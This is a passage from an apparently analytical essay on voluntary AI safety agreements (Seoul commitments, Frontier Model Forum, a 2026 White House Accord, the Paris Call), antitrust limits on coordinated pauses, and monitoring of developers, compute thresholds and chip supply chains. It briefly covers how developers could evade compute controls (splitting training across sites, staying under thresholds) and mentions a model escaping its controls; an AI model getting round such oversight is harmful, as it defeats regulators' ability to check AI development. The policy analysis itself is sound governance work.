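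This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that more knowledge increases the danger, but developers can use what they learn differently in the two models. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close can only make them more reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other over time, so a firm that sees its rival holding back can safely do the same. Developers without an agreement may be safer knowing less about one another's abilities, but those with one need to know whether the others are keeping it.

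## Agreements signed so far and the antitrust obstacle

AI developers have signed several safety agreements since 2023. None covers more than six of the ten organisations that were near the frontier in September 2026, and none sets a common limit on what its signatories may build. Antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, gives developers one reason to avoid such limits.

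### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from its models would be intolerable, and to publish a framework for staying below them before a summit in Paris in February 2025. The text, which the British government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), also includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

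Six of the ten near-frontier developers signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu. Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and Thinking Machines did not yet exist. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a separate set of commitments in December 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the two sets.

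Many signatories missed the deadline. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies with published frameworks as of December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit. All 12 are among the 20 companies that signed at Seoul or joined later, so the list leaves out 8 signatories, including Z.ai. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

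No outside body rules on whether a company has kept its commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the safety documentation weeks later, and 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking the commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and the dispute ended there because the commitments don't give anyone the job of settling it.

The thresholds also proved easy to move because each company sets its own. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework saying it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise in its policy to stop training more capable models if its safety measures were not ready. Its leaders told *TIME* that stopping alone made little sense while competitors continued. Theory predicts this behaviour from developers that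 cannot count on one another. The promise to stop was easy to keep in 2024, when no model was close to the thresholds, and became harder to keep as models improved.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six members except Microsoft and Amazon were in the September group of ten near-frontier developers, so the Forum covers four of the ten.

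The members support safety research and compare methods of testing models. In March 2025 they also agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They have no deadlines, and no outsider checks what they share. This arrangement can spread a warning quickly, but it is a weak way to catch a defector because each company chooses what to tell the others.

### The White House Accord

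The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further on checks. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general; Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*.) Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX's xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Five of the signatories were near the frontier, so the Accord covers half of the ten near-frontier developers and all six American ones except Thinking Machines. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the companies agreed the text, but neither company signed.

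*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the signatories promised. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into computer systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor should check it again. A committee of independent directors should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

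Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, proposed the accord and circulated the draft, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Meta's best model was then six to seven months behind the leader's. The accord contains no slowdown, though a developer in Meta's position would gain from one that bound only the leaders. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

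At first the Accord had no penalties or dates. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and agreed on a timetable with the companies on 3 December.

| By the end of | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
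| December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safeguards |
| January 2027 | Adopt basic internal rules for these safeguards |
| January 2027 | Try to convene its independent directors to check compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The last row is a weaker commitment than the others because, in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim to" have the committee meet by that date.

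Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. This kind of audit can catch a careless engineering team, but it does little to reassure rivals, who need to know within weeks whether the others are keeping their promises. That weakness matters less at present because companies have little to gain by cheating. For example, an audit costing $20 million would be 0.06% of OpenAI's total costs in 2025, so the company would save little by skipping it.

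The auditors could later help developers coordinate a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a scheme in which several developers use the same auditor and all agree to pause if any model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. The Accord provides part of what this scheme requires, but developers would still need common tests, a common auditor or at least shared results, and an agreed consequence for failure.

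### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, has more government signatories but fewer of the most important developers. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the total to nine governments, and omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

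Anthropic and OpenAI were the only near-frontier developers on either list. The other eight (Google, Meta, SpaceX, Thinking Machines and the four Chinese developers) did not join the Call. Neither did the governments of the United States and China, where all ten developers are based.

The agreement makes ambitious commitments despite its modest membership. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments and companies also promise a common framework for testing models, a public collection of test results in a standard format, and rapid alerts about serious incidents. Shared test results would help rivals monitor one another much more than reports to a company's own board would.

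The signatories will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company that already allows some outside testing may not have to change anything. They agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incident reports between companies would help. The Call sets no deadlines. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the Call lacks teeth.

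The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as matters needing immediate results. The Dutch version, published a day later, adds verification, a small change that may show some signatories want to move toward it.

### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments, which could in principle reach all ten developers, have made much less progress than the companies. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Within about a week, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

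Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

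These exchanges do not oblige any developer to do anything. The incident channel may still be useful, because two governments that can quickly explain an accident to each other are less likely to mistake it for an attack or a broken promise. But the channel would not show a government what the other country's companies were training.

### Did smaller agreements promise more?

Theory suggests that the more parties join an agreement, the less each gives up. The agreements among companies fit that prediction only loosely. The table uses the September 2026 lags, measured by the usual pace of progress.

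| Agreement | Companies | Near-frontier developers (of 10) | Within six months of the frontier (of 6) | Deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | 6 | 4 | 3 | None | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 | 6 | 4 | February 2025 | None required |
| White House Accord, 2026 | 6 | 5 | 4 | December 2026 and January 2027 | Auditor hired by each company |
| Paris Call, 2026 | 9 or 10 | 2 | 2 | None | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" |

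All four agreements have full coverage with a three-month cut-off, because Anthropic and OpenAI joined every one. The wider cut-offs also include Moonshot and Alibaba, which joined none of the agreements.

The Seoul agreement was the largest and, on paper, promised the most. Only its signatories said they would not build a model if they could not make it safe enough. They could promise this partly because each chose its own definition of "safe enough". The six signatories of the Accord promised less but accepted specific dates and an outside auditor, so it is at least possible to check whether a company has hired an auditor. The Frontier Model Forum also had few members, but it did not set deadlines.

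Four agreements are too few to separate the effect of the number of developers from everything else that changed between 2023 and 2026. None of the groups that signed them, large or small, has accepted a shared limit on development. Having fewer developers may make such a limit easier to negotiate, but it hasn't been enough to produce one.

### Why a small group attracts suspicion

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without considering their benefits. They judge most others by comparing the harm to competition with the benefits, giving heavy weight to the companies' market power.

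A joint pause by three or four leading developers would fare badly under this test. Together they sell most of what customers regard as the best AI, so customers who wanted something better during the pause couldn't buy it elsewhere. If Moonshot or Alibaba could soon offer an equally good model, the pause would harm customers less and be easier to defend legally, but it would also do less for safety.

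AI developers may not be able to defend a joint pause by arguing that racing could lead to disaster. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers made a similar argument for a ban on competitive bidding, saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider it, because Congress had already chosen competition and the engineers were in effect saying that competition itself was harmful.

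Shared tests are easier to defend under antitrust law. For example, a shared test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon lets customers and governments compare products, and each developer still decides for itself what to build and when to release it. The legal risk rises if the companies also agree to withhold any model that fails.

Antitrust law can also protect safety. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls. The case ended in a settlement that prohibited such agreements. If AI companies used their regular meetings under the Accord to agree that none of them would exceed the minimum standards, they would risk a similar lawsuit.

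### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

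The subscribers have to show that an agreement existed. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone is not enough, because rivals often react to the same conditions in the same way. The four companies would have a strong defence if each had only said that AI was moving too fast. They could also point out that American law protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, even regulation that would reduce competition. Much public support for a slowdown consists of such requests.

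Public statements can still cause legal trouble when they are meant for competitors. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts. Its chief executive had described on a call with investors how the company would end a price war if its main rival cooperated. The FTC called this an invitation to collude, although the rival had not accepted.

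That case points to a problem for safety. "We will pause if our rivals do" is among the most useful things a developer can say, because it assures rivals that their restraint would not be wasted. But it also sounds like an offer to make a deal with competitors, so the developer's lawyers would much prefer "the government should require everyone to pause". That statement is legally safer but gives rivals no assurance about what the developer will do in the meantime.

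The possible damages give lawyers good reason to be cautious. Successful plaintiffs in American antitrust cases receive three times their losses, and each member of the conspiracy can be liable for the whole sum. Suppose a slowdown made a subscription worth $1 a month less to each of 50 million people for a year. They would lose $600 million in total, and the companies could owe $1.8 billion.

Before the suit, Dario Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety. Sam Altman had replied that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Both are partly right. Developers have shared information about threats and testing methods through the Frontier Model Forum for years without a waiver, and the Accord's audits don't appear to need one either. An agreement to delay models or cap training is much riskier legally, and legal protection would make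 the most difference there.

### Lawful ways to cooperate

A binding rule would avoid most of the antitrust problem. If Congress or a regulator required every developer to pass the same test before releasing a model, the companies would be obeying the law, not making an agreement with one another. The rule would also apply to companies that refuse to volunteer. The United States has so far relied on self-regulation instead, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes the Accord as a continuation of that approach. Its signatories accept that legislation might eventually make sense.

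Informal government support offers much less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their plan to support petrol prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is a vice chair of the task force behind the Accord. His involvement makes a federal case against the agreed audits unlikely, but by the same reasoning it does not give the signatories immunity for whatever they later agree.

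Governments can also disagree about which agreements between companies to support. In 2019, the Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California to meet stricter emissions standards than the federal government wanted. It closed the investigation the following year without bringing a case. An AI agreement sponsored by one administration could similarly be opposed by the next.

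Congress can grant exemptions from antitrust law, and some already exist. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can organise a voluntary agreement among competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under it. It did this in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A similar arrangement for AI could cover specific conversations with officials present, such as how to respond to a model that had escaped its controls. A wide exemption would be harder to justify, because companies allowed to discuss delaying a dangerous model might also discuss delaying a profitable improvement.

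In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Computer security offers a good precedent for such guidance. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC announced that properly designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to break antitrust law. Companies that had been nervous about sharing this information could then show the announcement to their lawyers. Similar guidance could describe which safety tests, incident reports and audit results AI developers may share. A company can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

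Guidance can be issued quickly, but it is also easy to withdraw. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which had stood since 2000. The best argument for going to Congress is that guidance binds only the agencies that issue it. The chatbot subscribers could have sued even if the Justice Department had approved of everything the companies said.

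Developers don't need permission to make separate commitments. One can announce that it will not release a model above a certain level of risk, and a rival can decide to do the same, provided they don't arrange it between themselves. Companies can make such commitments more credible by publishing audit results that show whether they keep them. But this route relies on tacit cooperation, which pairs of participants sometimes achieved in laboratory experiments and groups of four never did. This kind of cooperation is the easiest to defend in court, but it is also the least likely to hold with three or four leading developers and several followers close behind.

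## How the number affects monitoring and compute governance

Safety agreements are easier to keep when members learn of breaches quickly, but the agreements signed so far leave most of the checking to auditors that each company hires. A stricter system could monitor developers, AI models, data centres or chip suppliers. The numbers in these four groups are easy to confuse, but they differ widely and need not rise together.

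### Developers, models, data centres and suppliers

Ten developers were within twelve months of the frontier in September 2026. A regulator has more models than developers to review, because each developer releases several. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), about half the number used to train the original GPT-4. Twelve developers made these models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

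Heavy use of compute is a poor guide to who is near the frontier. Only six of those twelve developers were in the September group. The list includes Saudi Aramco and Inflection but not Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek. The two groups differ partly because the newest models on the list date from about mid-2025. Epoch AI found another 22 models that might have passed the threshold.

Relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). An inspector who knew of all these sites would still have to find out who was using them, since owners such as SpaceX rent capacity to rivals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the AI laboratories of Google and Meta used roughly another 15%.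 More than half was therefore held by other organisations or used for other work, such as running recommendation systems.

Far fewer companies supply AI chips than develop models, and some steps in making the chips depend on a single firm. A new developer gives a regulator several more models to review, but it may rent space in an existing data centre and depends on the same chip suppliers as most of its rivals.

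### The chance of one hidden breach

Suppose each developer has a 5% chance each year of breaking the rules without anybody noticing, and that these chances are independent. With N developers, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^N.

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of a violation each year, the chance of at least one violation in a year is 19% with four developers, 34% with eight and 64% with twenty. Extra years have the same effect as extra developers, so the chance is also 64% for four developers over five years. To keep the yearly chance at 19% with twenty developers, inspectors would have to cut each developer's chance from 5% to about 1%.

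The table compares this calculation with two cases in which the simple assumptions fail. All the figures are illustrations.

| Developers | Independent, 5% each | Half the risk from a shared flaw | Fixed team of inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 12% | 19% |
| 8 | 34% | 21% | 57% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 74% |
| 20 | 64% | 42% | over 99% |

Breaches are not independent when the monitoring method has a flaw that every developer can exploit, such as a test that all of them know how to pass. The shared-flaw column assumes a 2.5% chance each year that such a flaw lets everyone cheat at once, plus a separate chance of about 2.6% that each developer cheats on its own. Breaches then cluster in fewer years, so the chance of at least one breach is lower. But the average number of breaches stays the same, and a year in which every developer cheats is probably worse than several years in which only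 one does.

In the last column, a fixed number of inspectors divide their time among all the developers, so each developer's chance of an undetected breach rises in proportion to the number of developers. A regulator whose staff does not grow with the industry could be in this position. Going from four developers to eight triples the chance of at least one undetected breach.

Breaches can also spread, because a developer that suspects a rival of cheating has less reason to comply. More developers also means more false accusations. If inspectors wrongly accuse each developer once every twenty years on average, a group of twenty will face an average of one false accusation a year, and any of these could end an agreement that everyone was keeping.

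The calculation treats a breach by a developer a year behind the frontier as equal to a breach by the leader. Inspectors could instead spend most of their time on the leading developers, of which there will probably be only three or four. But they could not ignore the followers, who may be more tempted to cheat, as participants who fell behind were in the race experiment.

### The cost of audits and case-by-case review

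If ten developers inspected one another, they would need 90 inspections, because each would have to admit nine rivals. A shared inspectorate would need only ten, and could apply what it learned at one company to the next. Even twenty audits at $20 million each would cost little more than 1% of what OpenAI alone spent in 2025, so money is not the main obstacle.

Skilled people are harder to find. On 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The unit doing this work had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is between three and four people for each near-frontier developer, which might be enough for a yearly audit but leaves little time to examine every new model.

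The most demanding kind of review uses a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. Nuclear and railway regulators already require safety cases. The developer of an AI model might argue that the yearly chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million. The developer would have to support that claim with test results, expert opinion and an account of its safeguards.

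Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, argue that safety cases suit an industry with few developers. They compare them with specific rules, such as a list of required tests. Rules take a lot of work to write and update, but checking compliance is fairly easy. Safety cases make the developer, which usually knows more than the regulator, responsible for choosing methods, but each case needs its own expert review. With few developers and systems to cover, there is less review work in total, and reviewers can be quicker and more thorough.

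Suppose a regulator that sets detailed rules needs 20 staff to maintain them and half a person for each model it checks. If it relied on safety cases instead, it would need five staff to maintain general guidance and two people for each model. Either approach would take 25 staff at ten models a year. At three models, safety cases would take 11 staff and detailed rules about 22. At 40 models, safety cases would take 85 and detailed rules 40.

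Buhl and colleagues listed a small number of developers as only one of the conditions that make safety cases suitable. They thought it probably held in 2024, because frontier development was so expensive, but were unsure about the future. Safety cases also suit AI because nobody yet knows which precautions reliably work, and rules could lock in poor ones. The main worry is that a safety case can give false assurance. There is little direct evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, though most practitioners consider them effective. Reviewers also have to use their own judgement, so they may do favours for companies they deal with often, and such relationships are more likely in a small industry.

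### How many models will pass the thresholds

A regulator's workload grows much faster if it reviews models instead of developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published in April 2025 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), starts from the total compute used for AI and assumes that it grows about fourfold a year. It allocates 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It assumes that the largest training run uses between 5% and 50% of the training compute. It then uses past patterns to divide the training compute among models of different sizes, with about 90% going to models within a factor of ten of the largest. The ranges in brackets cover 90% of the results from running the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

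| Training compute | Models by the end of 2026 | Models by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ operations | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ operations | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ operations | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The counts for fixed thresholds are running totals, so they include old models that few people still use. They also include models sold only outside Europe, which EU law does not cover. Even so, a 36-person unit could not give 77 models the review that a safety case needs.

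Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) instead starts by projecting the size of the largest training run from the money invested, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then projects how many notable models there will be and how much less compute they will use than the largest run. In the middle scenario, about 30 models exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The conservative scenario gives 61 models in 2030 and the aggressive one 528.

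The conservative scenario shows that having fewer leading developers would not solve the regulator's problem. It assumes that investment levels off and only one or two developers can sustain it, with three models a year near the size of the largest training run. The number of models above 10²⁶ still reaches 61, because developers well behind the frontier keep passing the fixed threshold.

Epoch AI's middle scenario grows faster than GovAI's, which gives 47 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2027. Any agreement between the two forecasts is weak evidence, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of past models. GovAI's method gives ranges that include the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but its inputs come partly from those same years. The period since then is a somewhat better test. GovAI's central estimates were 23 models above 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end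 of 2025, and Epoch AI listed 33 by about mid-2025, roughly halfway between them.

The list stops too early to test the forecast of 51 to 119 models by the end of 2026, so its 33 models are only a minimum for the year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ in the coming months, which is consistent with the forecast. Counts at higher thresholds could fall short of forecasts. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers have put much of their compute into experiments that make training more efficient instead of into ever larger runs.

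The definition of a model matters too. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. A regulator that treated every such variant as a new model would have many more to review.

### Fixed, moving and size-based thresholds

Laws use thresholds to decide which developers have to do extra work. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A fixed threshold is easy to understand, and developers can estimate before training whether a model will exceed it. But the number of models above it keeps growing. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The European Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, but by April 2026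 it had not committed to doing so.

The fixed threshold also misses some models that a safety agreement would need to cover. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, falls just under the EU's threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, although the model put DeepSeek well inside the near-frontier group in September. Raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's workload but miss more of these models.

Developers can also deliberately stay below a threshold and still reach frontier capabilities. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a developer might fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing ones, expand a model or let it compute for longer before it answers. None of the threshold laws the paper reviews imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that the laws it compares rely on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent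 technical way to check them.

Another option is a threshold that moves with the largest training run. GovAI forecasts about 15 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run, with little change between 2025 and 2028. That stability would let a regulator plan its staffing. The range is wide, roughly 6 to 35, because the count depends on how many developers train models near the maximum size.

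However, a factor of ten would not cover the whole near-frontier group. At the rates of progress used above, a developer seven months behind needs a tenth of the leaders' compute, and one twelve months behind needs a fiftieth. To cover every developer within a year of the leaders, the threshold would have to be a fiftieth of the largest run, and it would then also cover many less capable models. A moving threshold also exempts new models because someone else has trained a larger one, even if they are as dangerous as models that last year's threshold covered.

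California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, bases developers' duties on both training compute and revenue. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". Most duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These larger companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

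A size test keeps the number of regulated companies low even when each releases many models. It also suits duties that apply to a whole organisation, such as protecting model weights or reporting incidents. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a start-up with enough investment can train a frontier model before it has any sales. Under SB 53, such a company would have only the lighter duties. DeepSeek's V4 Pro would not count as a frontier model, since its training compute was about a tenth of California's threshold.

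SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update these definitions, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines the frontier by time, with the same twelve-month cut-off as the near-frontier group, but acknowledges that any single threshold has problems. For safety agreements, the most practical choice may be to regulate large developers automatically and add smaller ones when their models do well enough on tests. The regulator would have to test many models briefly, but could limit detailed reviews to about ten developers.

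### Up the supply chain

Monitoring the supply of chips could make regulators less dependent on the number of developers. Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to compare how concentrated each stage of the chip supply chain is.

| Stage | Leading share | Index | Equal-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | 63% for three companies | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| AI chips | about 86% for one company | – | – |
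| Chip-design software | 74% for three companies | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% for one company | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Leading-edge chip manufacturing | 92% in Taiwan | – | – |
| Advanced packaging | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines for printing leading-edge chips | 100% for ASML | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Cloud companies rent computing power to many developers. Nvidia designs most of their AI chips and pays foundries such as TSMC to make them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply all the high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Packaging joins this memory to the processor. TSMC and other foundries print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

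If the number of near-frontier developers rose from ten to twenty, there would still be three memory makers and one supplier of these machines. If each memory maker had a 5% yearly chance of making a large sale that inspectors missed, the chance of at least one such sale in a given year would be 14%, however many developers there were. Akimitsu cites earlier research that gives further reasons why compute is easier to govern than ideas or data: outsiders can detect and count chips, and suppliers can refuse to sell them.

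Controlling this supply still takes several governments, because the key companies are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot reach most of the concentrated stages, which are abroad or state-controlled, so governments use export controls and industrial policy. Other countries can retaliate. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

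Chip sales records show who could train a large model, but not what anyone has trained. Cloud companies can supply some of the missing information because they know which customers rent large clusters. A US executive order of October 2023 required companies to report any cluster they hosted that had fast connections between its chips and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, about the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

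### What weakens controls on chips

The most serious problem is probably that training a model of a given capability takes less compute each year. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and governments prohibit runs above 10²⁴. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the low end of the range Barnett cites, the limit would prevent anyone from training such a model for a little over four years. If it fell tenfold a year, the limit would work for two years, and at 60-fold, the high end, for about thirteen and a half months. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would then have to monitor many more computers and prohibit more harmless work.

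Chinese chips also weaken controls. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia is already large enough to train a follower's model. If China built a complete chip supply chain of its own, foreign governments could no longer limit its developers by refusing to sell them chips, and would need China's cooperation even to count the chips. Barnett thinks a new way of making advanced chips is unlikely soon, since new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. But China can make progress with existing methods, and export controls give it a strong reason to try.

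Even if regulators know where the chips are, they may not know who is renting them. A developer could rent capacity from several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of the work. Developers might also learn to spread a large training run over many small sites connected by the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic. Looking for unusual traffic might fail against a skilled opponent, and monitoring smaller clusters would intrude on many more organisations.

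All these controls work much better on training than on use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. If the weights are public, controlling the largest data centres does little to stop people from using the model. This is a particular problem for models capable of AI research, since someone could use a small cluster to find better training methods. A regulator would then have to monitor even small clusters.

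### Verification between governments

Several researchers have designed systems that would let governments check each other's compliance. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one that would prohibit training runs above a set size. Governments would gather all but the smallest groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory to those sites. Monitoring equipment would check that nobody was using the chips for a prohibited run. Inspectors from other countries would verify these measures, and governments would restrict research that made the limit less effective.

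The amount of inspection needed would depend mainly on the number of sites and chips. For example, twenty developers sharing thirty data centres might be easier to monitor than five developers with a hundred data centres.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would prohibit training above a set number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The highest limit would have permitted every model with a training compute estimate on Epoch AI's list of 33, including the largest, Grok-3, while the lowest would have prohibited all of them and DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

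The strictest proposal also requires monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. The threshold may be this low because a single unmonitored cluster would then take five years to reach the prohibited amount of computation. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, a fifth of that amount. Someone who combined many clusters could reach the limit much sooner, which is why scattered training worries Barnett.

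A government could not easily prove that it had no hidden chips. Military sites are the hardest case, since few countries would let a rival inspect them. Governments that did not trust the monitoring equipment could switch chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm they were off, but they would lose the economic value of running existing models. Inspectors could also interview leading researchers. There are so few of them that a secret programme might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed.

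Verification is much less useful after someone has built a dangerous model. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could delete its copies and still be unable to convince a rival that none remained. Barnett therefore wants governments to start tracking chips before they decide whether to slow AI development. Tracking chips would be excessive if the aim were only to make companies publish safety plans, since ordinary audits can check that at far lower cost.

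### How controls change the number

Controls on chips and models also affect how many developers there are to regulate. American export limits, for example, probably keep some Chinese companies out of the leading group, but could raise the total if they split the world into two markets. The model-count forecasts leave much of this out. Epoch AI does not account for regulation, and GovAI warns that rules could discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold.

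Compliance costs mainly affect developers behind the leaders. A $20 million yearly audit bill would be trivial for OpenAI but would equal 14% of MiniMax's disclosed spending on research compute over a year. In Sutton's model, the bill adds to the fixed set-up cost, which has little influence on the number of leading firms once the market is very large. Strict rules could therefore leave three or four leading developers in place while reducing the number of companies close behind them. Exempting small developers would avoid this but leave more of them unmonitored.

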